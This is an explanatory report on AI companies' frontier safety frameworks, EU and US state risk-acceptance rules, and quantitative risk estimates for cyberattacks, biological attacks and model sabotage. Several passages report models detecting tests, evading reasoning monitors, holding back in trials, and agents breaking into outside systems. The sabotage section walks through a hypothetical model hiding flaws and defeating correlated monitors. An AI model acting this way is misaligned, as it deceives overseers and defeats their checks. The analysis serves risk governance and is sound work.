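OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, covers two newer models. It rates both as Critical for cybersecurity and High for biological and chemical weapons, according to the findings quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra is also the first model OpenAI has released at the High level for AI self-improvement. Mowshowitz doubts that either model deserves a Critical rating in biology but isn't confident of this.

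In less than three months, Critical ratings had gone from unprecedented to routine. Meanwhile, some of the evidence for the safeguards weakened. OpenAI found that the new models were easier to trick and adjusted what they refuse, but according to Mowshowitz this only partly solved the problem. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested. In some tests it was also better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

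Mowshowitz expects that this kind of monitoring will soon have little value in the cases that matter most, if it has any now. He accepts that monitors with access to both the reasoning and the actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape. A written justification for releasing GPT-6 Astra should have listed the loss of readable reasoning as a condition that would undermine the justification. If it did, the November results were a reason to reconsider the release.

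### Google DeepMind's critical capability levels

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. The third version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, from September 2025, defines them as levels at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without mitigation. They cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and the automation of AI research. The company also has a more exploratory approach to models that might undermine human control.

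Some of these definitions refer to expected harm, which combines severity with probability. A model reaches the level for weapons if it helps groups with low or medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. Suppose a model raises the yearly chance of an attack that would kill 10,000 people from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000. The added harm is ten expected deaths a year:

10,000 × (2/1,000 − 1/1,000) = 10

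The framework gives no figure for judging whether ten is severe. In principle, though, Google DeepMind must consider how likely an attack is before deciding whether a model has crossed the threshold, while OpenAI can decide that from the model's ability alone.

Google DeepMind runs early warning tests, each with an alert threshold set below the critical level. The gap gives the company time to prepare, since a model may improve between rounds of testing. When a model sets off an alert, the company has to plan a response, even if the model has not reached the critical level.

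If a model reaches a critical level, Google DeepMind reviews a safety case before releasing the model. The case must show that safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level, which Google DeepMind, like OpenAI, does not define numerically. The September 2025 version extended these reviews to large internal deployments of models that could speed up AI research.

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework named three bodies that might approve a response plan: Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. One or several of them could approve a plan, and the framework did not assign greater risks to a more senior body. It also warned that Google DeepMind might not follow its own protocols if other developers did not adopt similar ones, which leaves it about as much room to depart from them as Anthropic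 and OpenAI have with theirs.

### Meta and xAI

Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 works backwards from harm. Staff first describe catastrophic outcomes, such as the spread of a biological weapon, then the scenarios that could lead to them, and then the abilities an attacker would need from a model. Meta stops development if a model would uniquely enable one of these scenarios and the company cannot reduce the risk. Of the companies' methods, this is the closest to a hazard analysis, and OpenAI says it helped shape OpenAI's five criteria. But the word "uniquely" makes the threshold depend on marginal risk, so a model that only matches a dangerous one already available might never cross it.

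xAI, the developer of Grok, sets the clearest numerical limits. Its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025 required a model to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biological and chemical weapons. It also limited lying to fewer than half the cases on MASK, a test that pressures models to contradict what they believe. An outsider with access to the same questions could check both results, but could not check a standard such as "sufficiently minimize". However, a model that lied in 49% of cases would pass, and neither rate is a probability of harm.

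## Risk acceptance in the EU Code of Practice and US state laws

Frontier frameworks began as voluntary promises, and governments have since turned parts of them into legal duties. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws requiring large developers to publish and follow a framework. In all four places the company still decides how much risk is acceptable, but the European rules put more conditions on that decision.

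The European Commission released a Code of Practice in July 2025 that sets out the European procedure. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU AI Act. A developer that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show its compliance another way. Signing is not conclusive proof of compliance.

### Four steps before release

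The safety chapter of the Code, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, deals with "systemic risks", meaning large-scale risks specific to the most capable models. Before a company that has signed releases a model, it must take four steps:

1. Staff identify the model's systemic risks. They must always include four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They also look for others, such as risks to public health or fundamental rights, and write scenarios for each risk.
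2. They analyse each risk. They test the model, gather outside evidence such as incident records and expert interviews, work out how the harm could come about, and estimate its probability and severity.
3. They compare the results with acceptance criteria that the company has already written into its framework, and leave a safety margin.
4. If the risks are not acceptable, they add safeguards and start again from the first step.

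The first step is closer to a military hazard analysis than anything in Anthropic's or OpenAI's rules is. The Code lists possible sources of risk beyond the model's abilities, including the model's access to tools, how closely people supervise it, and how vulnerable its surroundings are. An infusion pump manufacturer that let its coding agent install changes without review would alter several of these sources without changing the model.

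In the second step, "Signatories will estimate the probability and severity of harm for the systemic risk." Many frontier frameworks have no such duty. The estimate can be a number, but Samwald and colleagues also allow a single word, such as "moderate", or a pair of ratings, such as "unlikely" and "high". They do not define these words, so these verbal estimates can be as hard to interpret as the ratings in Anthropic's Risk Report.

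### Criteria fixed in advance

For each of the four mandatory risks, the company must sort models into measurable tiers by capability. It may also consider how a model tends to behave or an estimate of the risk. At least one tier must be beyond the model's current abilities. The company describes the safeguards each tier would require, explains why its criteria keep the risk acceptable, and estimates when its models will pass the highest tier they have reached.

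These tiers are, in effect, capability thresholds. The company must consider its estimates of probability and severity when deciding whether a risk is acceptable, but it does not have to set a maximum probability. It could estimate that a new model would double the chance of an attack and still accept the risk because the model had stayed in the same tier, if it could justify doing so.

The Code requires companies to set tiers for the four mandatory risks and allows different criteria only for other risks. Manipulation is one of the four, so OpenAI's decision not to set tiers for it appears to conflict with the Code.

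The safety margin has to allow for three kinds of error. The model may improve after the assessment, the tests may have missed some of its abilities, and someone may get around the safeguards or switch them off, as happened with Anthropic's biological weapons filters.

Suppose a company decides that a model needs stronger safeguards once it can complete 50% of the tasks in a weapons test. Users of its earlier models found better ways of prompting them, which raised scores by up to 10 points, and new tools added up to 5 more. A margin that covered both would have the company act at 35%:

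50 − 10 − 5 = 35

Another company might choose a margin of two points. The Code requires a margin "appropriate for the systemic risk" but gives no minimum.

Under the EU Code of Practice, a company can develop, release or use a model if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must hold the model back, restrict it or withdraw it, as necessary, and assess it again after adding safeguards. The Code makes no exception for a company whose competitors carry on, so on paper it is stricter than the policies of Anthropic or OpenAI. However, the company writes its own acceptance criteria, so it could try to justify one based on marginal risk.

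The Code itself uses marginal reasoning in one place. A company need not protect a model from theft if anyone can already download a more capable one. This is sensible because the thief would gain little.

### Responsibility inside the company

The Code divides responsibility for systemic risk into four roles. A company counts as meeting the requirement if it fills these roles as described below, to a degree suited to its risks.

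| Role | Who fills it |
|---|---|
| Oversight | A committee of the board, or an independent council |
| Ownership | Executives who run the work that creates the risk, such as the head of research |
| Support and monitoring | An executive such as a chief risk officer, who must not also run that work |
| Assurance | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside help where appropriate |

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report on how to interpret these rules, notes that they reflect best practice in other safety-critical industries. It focuses mostly on the division of roles, which it finds most in need of clarification, and includes a detailed checklist.

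The Code separates the executives who build models from the executive who monitors the risk. This improves on the military program office, where the program manager's own engineers estimate the risks. But none of the four roles explicitly includes accepting the remaining risk. The risk owners come closest, and the Code doesn't require more senior people to decide on larger risks. The company only has to describe how it made the decision and whether outsiders, including governments, influenced it.

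### The report to the AI Office

The company sends this description to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models. It forms part of a Model Report, which must also contain:

- a detailed justification for accepting the risks, including the safety margins
- the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail
- a comparison of the risks with safeguards in place and with the model's abilities fully drawn out
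- the results of the relevant tests, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each

The comparison shows how much the company relies on its safeguards, much as the initial and later risk ratings do in a military tracking record.

The report is due by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company can send the full report up to 15 business days later, as long as it first sends an interim version with the justification. The Office therefore may not see the argument until customers are already using the model, and the company does not need the Office's approval to release it.

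For its most capable models, the company generally updates the report at least every six months. It must also update the report if one of the listed conditions is met, or if an accident or near miss undermines the justification. The company publishes only a summary, and only if publishing it is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

### Signatories and enforcement

The list of signatories that the Commission published in August 2025 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. METR published a template to help developers write a matching framework, with sections on identifying, analysing and accepting risks.

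For the first year, the Commission could not enforce the Act against these developers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, even before release, and restrict access to them, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum would be €1.5 billion:

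€50 billion × 3/100 = €1.5 billion

The Office has few people for this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

The AI Office began enforcement by sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties to assess and reduce that risk. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, and Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, did not name the recipients.

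In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about test incidents in which their agents broke into other organisations' systems. The Office had found that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient, according to a summary of the story in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

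Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to testing before release. Many of its duties apply once a company puts a model on the market, but a company may test a model that nobody outside it can use. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that a model kept in-house is outside the law. This question matters for risk acceptance because a company can expose other people to a dangerous model long before it decides to release it.

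Even if the Act covered every test, companies would still make choices that affect whether a model appears safe, such as when to stop testing. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that the Office is enforcing rules against definitions that the companies partly wrote, and that companies do not have to disclose these choices as choices. She proposes a public classification of these decisions that would leave companies free to make them. Her criticism is slightly overstated, since companies that sign the Code must record key decisions in their risk assessments and show them to the Office on request. But the public has no right to see these records, and the Code sets no common standard for when testing is sufficient.

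### How three states define catastrophic risk

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, most of Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day, but its rules on frameworks and audits do not take effect until 1 January 2028.

The heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* notes that New York took both figures from California.

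In California and New York, catastrophic risk means a "foreseeable and material" risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to a billion dollars in damage, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escapes its developer's or user's control, or carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. Illinois closely follows their definitions and thresholds, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

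Legislators have set a threshold for severity but not for probability. The word "material" rules out trivial risks, but a developer can't determine from it whether a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 51 people is too high.

California's lawmakers also wrote a form of marginal risk into the definition of catastrophic risk. A paper from the California State Assembly lists an exemption for information that is publicly available elsewhere in substantially the same form, so a model that only repeats a published chemistry textbook does not create a catastrophic risk.

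### What companies must publish

California requires large developers to "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework, according to a summary by the California Legislature. New York requires an identical framework, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The framework explains, among other things, how the developer sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, according to the law firm Davis Polk. In Illinois, it must also cover safeguards, cybersecurity, internal governance, outside evaluation and the company's own use of its models, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

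A developer must publish a transparency report before it releases a new or substantially changed model. A large developer's report must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. The states also require information about models kept inside the company. In New York, large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risk from these models every three months, or on another agreed schedule, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*.

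These laws have force because they require a company to "implement" its framework. Suppose xAI's framework still contained its 50% limit on lying in the MASK test. If xAI released a model that lied in 55% of cases, California could probably take action. The state could not act merely because the limit was 50% rather than 5%. A company can also publish a new framework with a looser limit, much as Anthropic replaced its old promise to pause.

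### Reporting incidents

The deadlines for reporting an incident vary more than the frameworks do.

| Regime | Normal deadline | Faster deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code | 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 10 days for a death, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 2 for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
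| California | 15 days | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York | 72 hours | 24 hours, in the same circumstances |
| Illinois | 72 hours | 24 hours, in the same circumstances |

In Illinois, the reporting period starts when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has happened, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Under the EU Code of Practice, it starts when the company learns that its model was involved. The first report can be incomplete, followed by updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

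A short reporting deadline helps only if the incident qualifies. IRMI explains that New York's definition covers loss of control of a model if it causes death or bodily injury. The definition also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and materially increases catastrophic risk. If an agent broke into a stranger's network but injured nobody, New York might therefore not require a report, while the European Code could require one within five days.

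California's legislators narrowed their bill in a similar way, limiting some categories of incident to events that cause harm. System safety engineers would regret this, because a near miss reveals a hazard before anyone dies from it. Companies that sign the European Code include data on related near misses when they report a serious incident.

### The Illinois audits

From 2028, Illinois will require a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year. Neither California nor New York requires this, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). The auditor can have no financial interest in the developer, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days, according to a fact sheet from the technology supplier Carahsoft. The developer must keep the full report for the life of the model plus five years.

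The audit checks whether a developer followed its own framework, so it cannot make up for a weak one. Suppose a developer promises to release a model only if its filters block at least 60% of dangerous requests, and they block 62%. An auditor could confirm that the developer kept its promise even though 38% of dangerous requests get through. An auditor could still catch failures that the developer missed, such as a filter that was supposed to run everywhere but didn't.

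The penalties are small for companies of this size. In Illinois, the maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Carahsoft, and only the state's attorney general can enforce the law. New York's original bill set the corresponding maximums at $10 million and $30 million, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

### Federal pressure on the state laws

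In December 2025, the White House issued an order meant to limit state AI laws through Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding. The order did not address whether a particular model was safe to release.

Federal rules could also replace some state duties with the states' consent. Illinois must list any federal requirements that are at least substantially equivalent to its own on incident reporting, catastrophic risk reduction and independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. New York can approve federal standards for incident reporting. These provisions would spare companies duplicate reporting, but they do not themselves give a federal agency a say before a model is released.

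### Who can object

A military official needs the user representative's agreement before accepting a serious or high risk. Neither the European Code nor the state laws give anyone outside the company such a veto. Outsiders can complain or report what they know, and regulators can act on those complaints and reports, usually after the company has decided whether to accept the risk.

| Regime | Who sets the limit | Who judges whether a model meets it | Who can object |
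|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | The company, in advance and with a written justification | The company; the AI Office can check its reasoning and run its own tests | The AI Office, which can restrict a model or seek a fine. The public, whistleblowers and businesses that build on the model can complain to it. |
| California | The company, in its published framework | The company | The attorney general, if the company breaks the law or its own framework. Whistleblowers have legal protection. |
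| New York | The company, in its published framework | The company | The attorney general and a new office in the Department of Financial Services, for breaches. The public can report incidents. |
| Illinois | The company, in its published framework | The company; from 2028, an outside auditor checks compliance | The attorney general, for breaches. Whistleblowers have legal protection, and the public can report incidents. |

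## Estimating severity and probability for three AI hazards

Under the European Code of Practice, companies must estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, but they can choose how. The accuracy of their estimates depends mostly on how often the harm has happened before. Criminals already use AI in cyberattacks, and police and security firms keep records of the damage. Very few people have attacked others with biological weapons, and no misaligned model has yet caused a catastrophe through sabotage. Companies can therefore make a rough estimate of the risk from cyberattacks, but an estimate for sabotage made with the same method would be little more than opinion.

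### Probabilistic risk assessment

Engineers often use probabilistic risk assessment to estimate the probability of a rare accident. They start with an event that could cause an accident, follow what happens as each safeguard works or fails, and multiply the probabilities along each path that ends in harm.

Suppose a nuclear power station loses its outside electricity once in ten years. Its backup generator fails to start one time in 100, and its batteries run out too early one time in 20:

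1/10 × 1/100 × 1/20 = 1/20,000

The station would lose all power about once in 20,000 years. Engineers can work out this rate even though the accident has never happened, because they have records of how often many generators and batteries fail.

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* that engineers can't divide a modern AI model into components with known failure rates. The model may also fail in ways that no one has diagrammed. They compare the model to a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. They still trace paths from the model to the harm, but they estimate likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as factors of ten, and write down the assumptions behind each estimate.

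For deliberate misuse, the calculation is simpler. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, multiply three quantities for each kind of attack:

expected harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

An AI model can increase any of the three. The risk it adds is the expected harm with the model minus the expected harm without it.

### AI-assisted cyberattack

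*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), published by the research organisation SaferAI, contains one of the most detailed estimates of this kind. It models nine types of cyberattack. In one, gangs of about ten people attack businesses with 75 to 250 employees, steal their data, lock their files and demand a ransom. The table gives the 5th and 95th percentiles in brackets.

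| Link in the chain | Without AI | With the best AI of late 2025 | Basis of the figure without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of gangs | 10 (1 to 40) | 12 (4 to 58) | Reports on criminal groups, reduced by assumed shares |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 (75 to 500) | 215 (71 to 588) | Mainly an estimate of how much work ten people can do |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 6.4% | 11% | Judgement about nine steps, each with a 50% to 90% chance |
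| Loss per successful attack | $0.8 million | $0.9 million | Surveys of victims and data on ransom payments |

Without AI, the expected loss is about $102 million a year:

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million = $102 million

The same multiplication with the AI figures gives about $255 million:

12 × 215 × 0.11 × $0.9 million = $255 million

On these central figures, AI adds about $150 million a year to the damage from one type of attack. But the inputs for the case with AI are much less well supported than those for the case without it. They come from a language model that played the roles of five security specialists and estimated how much an AI able to complete certain test tasks would help criminals. Nine human experts estimated the same scenario, and the increase in risk they expected was sometimes more than ten times larger. One of them gave a figure that was a third of the starting value,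 apparently without considering that value.

Even the figures without AI depend on a series of assumptions. To count the gangs, Murray and colleagues started with about 700 groups and individuals who rent ransomware from larger criminal organisations. They assumed that about 200 of these were ten-person gangs, that 40% of those attacked businesses of the right size, that 40% of the remainder both stole and locked data, and that 29% of what was left broke in by the method in the scenario:

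200 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.29 = 9

They rounded this to ten. If each of the three percentages were half as large again, there would be about 31 gangs.

The result also needs a range, because each estimate behind it has one. If every figure without AI were at the low end of its range, the yearly loss would be about $29,000, and if every figure were at the high end, it would be about $16 billion. Neither is realistic, because the estimates are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. Murray and colleagues therefore drew a random value for each link from the experts' ranges, multiplied the values, and repeated this 100,000 times. For the best AI of late 2025, 90% of the results fell between $8.8 million and $1.75 billion, a roughly 200-fold difference.

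The range was $30 million to $2.9 billion for an AI that could complete every task in both sets of tests. Anterola and colleagues report that models had reached about 93% on one of the two sets by July 2026.

A range this wide is still useful because Murray and colleagues could check it against records. If all the criminals who rent ransomware earned as much per person as the gangs in the model, they would collect about $600 million a year in ransoms. The recorded total for 2024 was $813 million. This comparison would probably have revealed an error by a factor of 100, but it does not confirm any single input.

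Records become outdated when people adapt to one another. Police disrupted the ransomware group LockBit in February 2024. The average ransom it received per attack in the United States fell from about $53,000 in the preceding years to about $30,000 in 2024 and $5,000 in 2025. The model also leaves out improvements in defence, which AI could speed up too.

Tests of AI models introduce a further error, because they show only the least a model can do. Anterola and colleagues describe a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that no model released before 2026 completed. In April 2026, one evaluation found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed it in three runs out of ten, and a later evaluation of the same model found six. Giving models ten times the computing budget improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. Small samples add more uncertainty, since the two runs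 out of ten that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 3% to 56%.

### The cost of cybercrime as a whole

A company deciding whether to release a model needs to know about cyberattacks of every type. *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs*, a paper from the AI governance research centre GovAI, estimates that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. An increase of $1 billion, the amount of damage that state laws use to define a catastrophe, would be 0.2% of the $500 billion estimate, too small to detect in figures this uncertain.

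Anterola and colleagues started from the $500 billion and estimated that public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion in harm a year. They chose the other inputs themselves, for illustration, and assumed that AI gives defenders no help. Nearly three-quarters of the added harm comes from common crimes such as phishing. If better defences prevented 75% of that share, the total added harm would fall to $30.7 billion a year.

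Their calculation is more useful for setting a target for safeguards. To keep the added harm to $1 billion a year, a company would have to reduce criminals' effective use of the model to about 1.5% of what it would be with public access:

1/67.9 = 0.015

Engineers could then measure how many criminals get past identity checks and filters. The 1.5% figure depends on the uncertain $500 billion figure, but it is easier to test than a promise to make risk "sufficiently" small. It also covers many small crimes combined, whereas the state laws refer to $1 billion of damage from a single incident.

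Years of ransomware data provide very little evidence about the probability of a single catastrophic cyberattack. GovAI's *Threat Modeling*, a list of its reports, describes one on whether AI could enable a catastrophic attack on the US power grid. Such an attack would cut power to around 100 million people for about a week, roughly 10,000 times the disruption of any cyberattack on a grid so far.

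### AI-assisted biological attack

The formula for a biological attack is the same, but Anterola and colleagues found that they could not responsibly fill it in. The yearly number of sophisticated attempts is effectively zero, nobody has observed a full attack of this kind succeed, and the number of deaths is hypothetical. Analysts therefore cannot correct a bad estimate with new figures, as they can for cybercrime.

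A long period without an attack is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose there has been no successful attack of a certain kind in 50 years. By the same rule that limits software testing, the true rate could still be as high as about 6% a year:

3/50 = 0.06

And for most of those 50 years, nobody had an AI model that could help.

Insurers face a similar problem with rare disasters. *Dark Speculation* (2025) adapts to AI one of their simplest models, in which disasters happen at random at some average rate and each causes a loss of random size. A company that insures houses can estimate both from past claims, but for an AI-assisted biological attack, someone has to imagine the cases before estimating either.

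Experiments can show whether a model helps people plan. According to Anterola and colleagues, the research institute RAND found no statistically significant difference in how workable plans were between teams that had only the internet and teams that also had a language model. That study used models from 2024 or earlier. In Anthropic's later trials, Claude Opus 4 multiplied participants' scores by 1.82 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just below the company's warning level of 2. The next model, Claude Opus 4.6, seemed slightly less helpful.

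The apparent drop could be chance, since the trials were small and Anthropic published no margins of error. The newer model may also have recognised the trial as a test and done worse than it could have. More participants would reduce the effect of chance but would not correct for a model holding back.

Even a reliable result would not give the probability of an attack, because the trial measures how much a model multiplies a group's chance of success, and the starting chance is unknown. Suppose a trial showed beyond doubt that a model doubles that chance. A chance of one in a million would become two in a million, which may be tolerable, but a chance of one in 100 would become one in 50.

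Analysts can try to build up the starting value from separate steps, but the way they combine the steps can matter more than the figures. If two steps each have a one in ten chance and are independent, the chance of completing both is one in 100. If every team skilled enough for one is also skilled enough for the other, it is one in ten. Alternatives matter too. A step that people can complete by any of three independent methods, each with a one in ten chance, has a 27% chance overall:

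1 − (9/10 × 9/10 × 9/10) = 0.27

An analyst who considered only one method would put it at 10%.

The uncertainty about severity is at least as large. Anthropic's August 2026 estimates for novel weapons ran from one in 20,000 to one in 50 per decade. For illustration, suppose such a weapon would kill between 10,000 and ten million people. The low ends multiply to half a death per decade:

10,000 × 1/20,000 = 0.5

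The high ends multiply to 200,000 deaths:

10,000,000 × 1/50 = 200,000

The high result is 400,000 times the low one, so an official could use these results to argue for either releasing a model or banning it.

In this situation most analysts turn to experts, but *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) warns that experts may give too much weight to a recent failure or a much-discussed danger. Experts who estimate the odds of a biological attack may never learn that they have made this mistake, as a weather forecaster soon would, so agreement among them is poor evidence that they are right.

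Anterola and colleagues did not publish a number for biological attacks. They described what evidence would be needed for such a number, including a standard test that covers an entire attack and that several companies accept. This is a sensible result for the method because it shows companies which study to fund next without giving them a figure that looks more reliable than it is.

### Sabotage by a misaligned model

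In a hypothetical case, an AI company relies on a model to write and review most of its code. The model has an aim its developers don't know about, and it secretly plants flaws in the company's security systems. Even the first quantity in the formula doesn't make sense for this hazard. Analysts can count criminal gangs and estimate how often each will try to attack because the gangs decide separately. But copies of the same model share the same training, so if one has a hidden aim, the others probably have it too, and all of them may act on it in the same circumstances.

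Murray and colleagues say their approach does not suit entirely new threats. Anterola and colleagues think it isn't yet feasible to model the harm from automated AI research, which could make loss of control more likely. They instead suggest a threshold based on speed, which a model would cross if it caused AI progress to run at least five times faster than its trend for three months.

Tests seem to offer a way around the lack of past cases, since a company can put a model in thousands of simulated situations and watch what it does. Say that before testing there is a one in 100 chance that the model has a dangerous hidden aim. The company runs 3,000 trials and sees nothing wrong. If a model with such an aim would give itself away in one trial out of 1,000, only about 5% of such models would pass. The chance that this one has the aim falls to about one in 2,000:

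(1/100 × 5/100) ÷ (1/100 × 5/100 + 99/100) = 1/2,000

But a model that recognised every test could pass them all whether or not it had the aim, so the chance that it had the aim would still be one in 100. The results look the same whether or not the model recognises the tests, but the correct estimate differs by a factor of 20. A million more trials of the same kind would not show which estimate is correct.

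#### Safeguards that fail together

A company might reply that it doesn't need to know the model's aims if it has enough safeguards. Suppose it has three, and each misses one act of sabotage in ten. If they fail independently, all three miss only one in 1,000:

1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 1/1,000

If half of each safeguard's misses have the same cause, all three safeguards fail together in at least one case out of 20, which is 50 times the rate in the first calculation. This could happen if all three rely on the model's written reasoning and the model hides its intentions there in one case out of 20.

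GPT-6 Astra sometimes evaded such monitors when OpenAI's testers told it to. The military's method of counting independent barriers has the same weakness, because three monitors that read the same text may provide little more protection than one.

#### The chance that the analysis is wrong

Very small probabilities have another problem. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, studied arguments that a disaster is extremely unlikely, such as the case for the safety of particle accelerators. They point out that the true risk has two parts:

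risk = (chance the argument is sound × risk if it is sound) + (chance it is flawed × risk if it is flawed)

Suppose a company argues that the chance of catastrophic sabotage is one in a billion. There is a one in 1,000 chance that the argument contains a serious mistake, and if it does, the risk is one in 1,000. The second part alone is one in a million:

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

That is 1,000 times the company's figure. Lowering the argument's own estimate further would hardly change the total. The company would do better to look for mistakes in the argument, for instance by paying outsiders to find them.

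Anthropic made a similar adjustment in August, when it raised its misalignment rating because of a general loss of confidence. This was reasonable, although nobody has a good way to quantify such a loss.

### Putting AI hazards in the risk matrix

Even with perfect estimates, the military's risk matrix would rank some of these hazards badly. Every catastrophe that frontier frameworks cover falls in the top severity category, which starts at one death or $10 million, so only probability affects its rating. The table compares four invented hazards, using the example probability numbers from the standard's appendix.

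| Hazard | Expected harm | Code | Risk level |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 1 in 2 million chance of killing ten million people | 5 deaths | 1E | Medium |
| A 1 in 900,000 chance of killing one person | About 0.000001 deaths | 1D | Serious |
| A 9 in 10,000 chance of losing $9 million | $8,100 | 2D | Medium |
| A 2 in 1 million chance of losing $10 million | $20 | 1D | Serious |

The danger to ten million people has an expected toll more than four million times that of the danger to one person, yet it gets the lower rating. A program manager alone could accept the danger to ten million, while the danger to one would need a more senior official and the agreement of a user representative. Similarly, in the financial examples, an expected loss of $8,100 is rated below an expected loss of $20, because the first involves a $9 million loss, just short of the top severity category, and the second has a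 probability of two in a million, just above the lowest probability level.

*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed that such reversals are a general weakness of the method. A matrix sorts continuous quantities into a few boxes, so it can give the higher rating to the smaller risk. Cox also found that decisions based on a matrix can be worse than random ones when more severe harms tend to be less likely. AI hazards roughly follow this pattern, ranging from frequent small frauds to unprecedented catastrophes.

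A matrix also gives people an incentive to divide hazards into smaller ones. If a system has a five in a million chance of killing someone, the code is 1D and the risk is serious. Engineers could instead list ten separate causes, each with a chance of five in ten million. Each would be coded 1E, a medium risk, and the program manager could sign for all ten even though the system would be as dangerous as before.

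The choice of unit matters even more for AI than for aircraft, because one model may serve millions of people. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) notes that a harm can be improbable in any single interaction and very probable over a year. Say that one conversation in ten billion leads to a death and that a model has a billion conversations a day:

1,000,000,000 × 365 × 1/10,000,000,000 = 36.5

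This is level E and a medium risk per conversation, but level A and a high risk per year, with 36 or 37 expected deaths. Ransomware also changes category when assessed per year. One successful attack in SaferAI's model costs about $0.8 million, which is marginal, but a year of them costs over $100 million, which is catastrophic.

Finally, a single box cannot show a wide range of estimates. Anthropic's estimates for novel weapons range from level D to level B per decade, so the risk could be serious or high. If the assessor must choose one box, the official who signs will not see this disagreement.

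Some of these faults matter less where the matrix is usually used. Most accidents in a weapons programme would kill a few people at most, and a rough rating is enough to decide which hazards to address first. Koessler and Schuett had reason to recommend the matrix to AI companies in 2023, when few of them rated severity or probability at all.

The Department of Defense also allows programmes to change the matrix with formal approval, so an AI version could have more columns for severity. But the new columns would need much stricter limits on probability. For one death, the boundary between a medium and a serious risk is one in a million. To keep the same expected number of deaths, the boundary for a million deaths would have to be one in a trillion:

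1/1,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 1/1,000,000,000,000

This would correct the ranking, but no analysis of an AI model is reliable enough to distinguish a probability of one in a trillion from one in a billion. An AI company would do better to give the expected harm as a range, state the worst plausible outcome separately, and send any hazard that could kill thousands to its most senior decision-makers, however unlikely it seems.

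### Limits on risk or limits on ability

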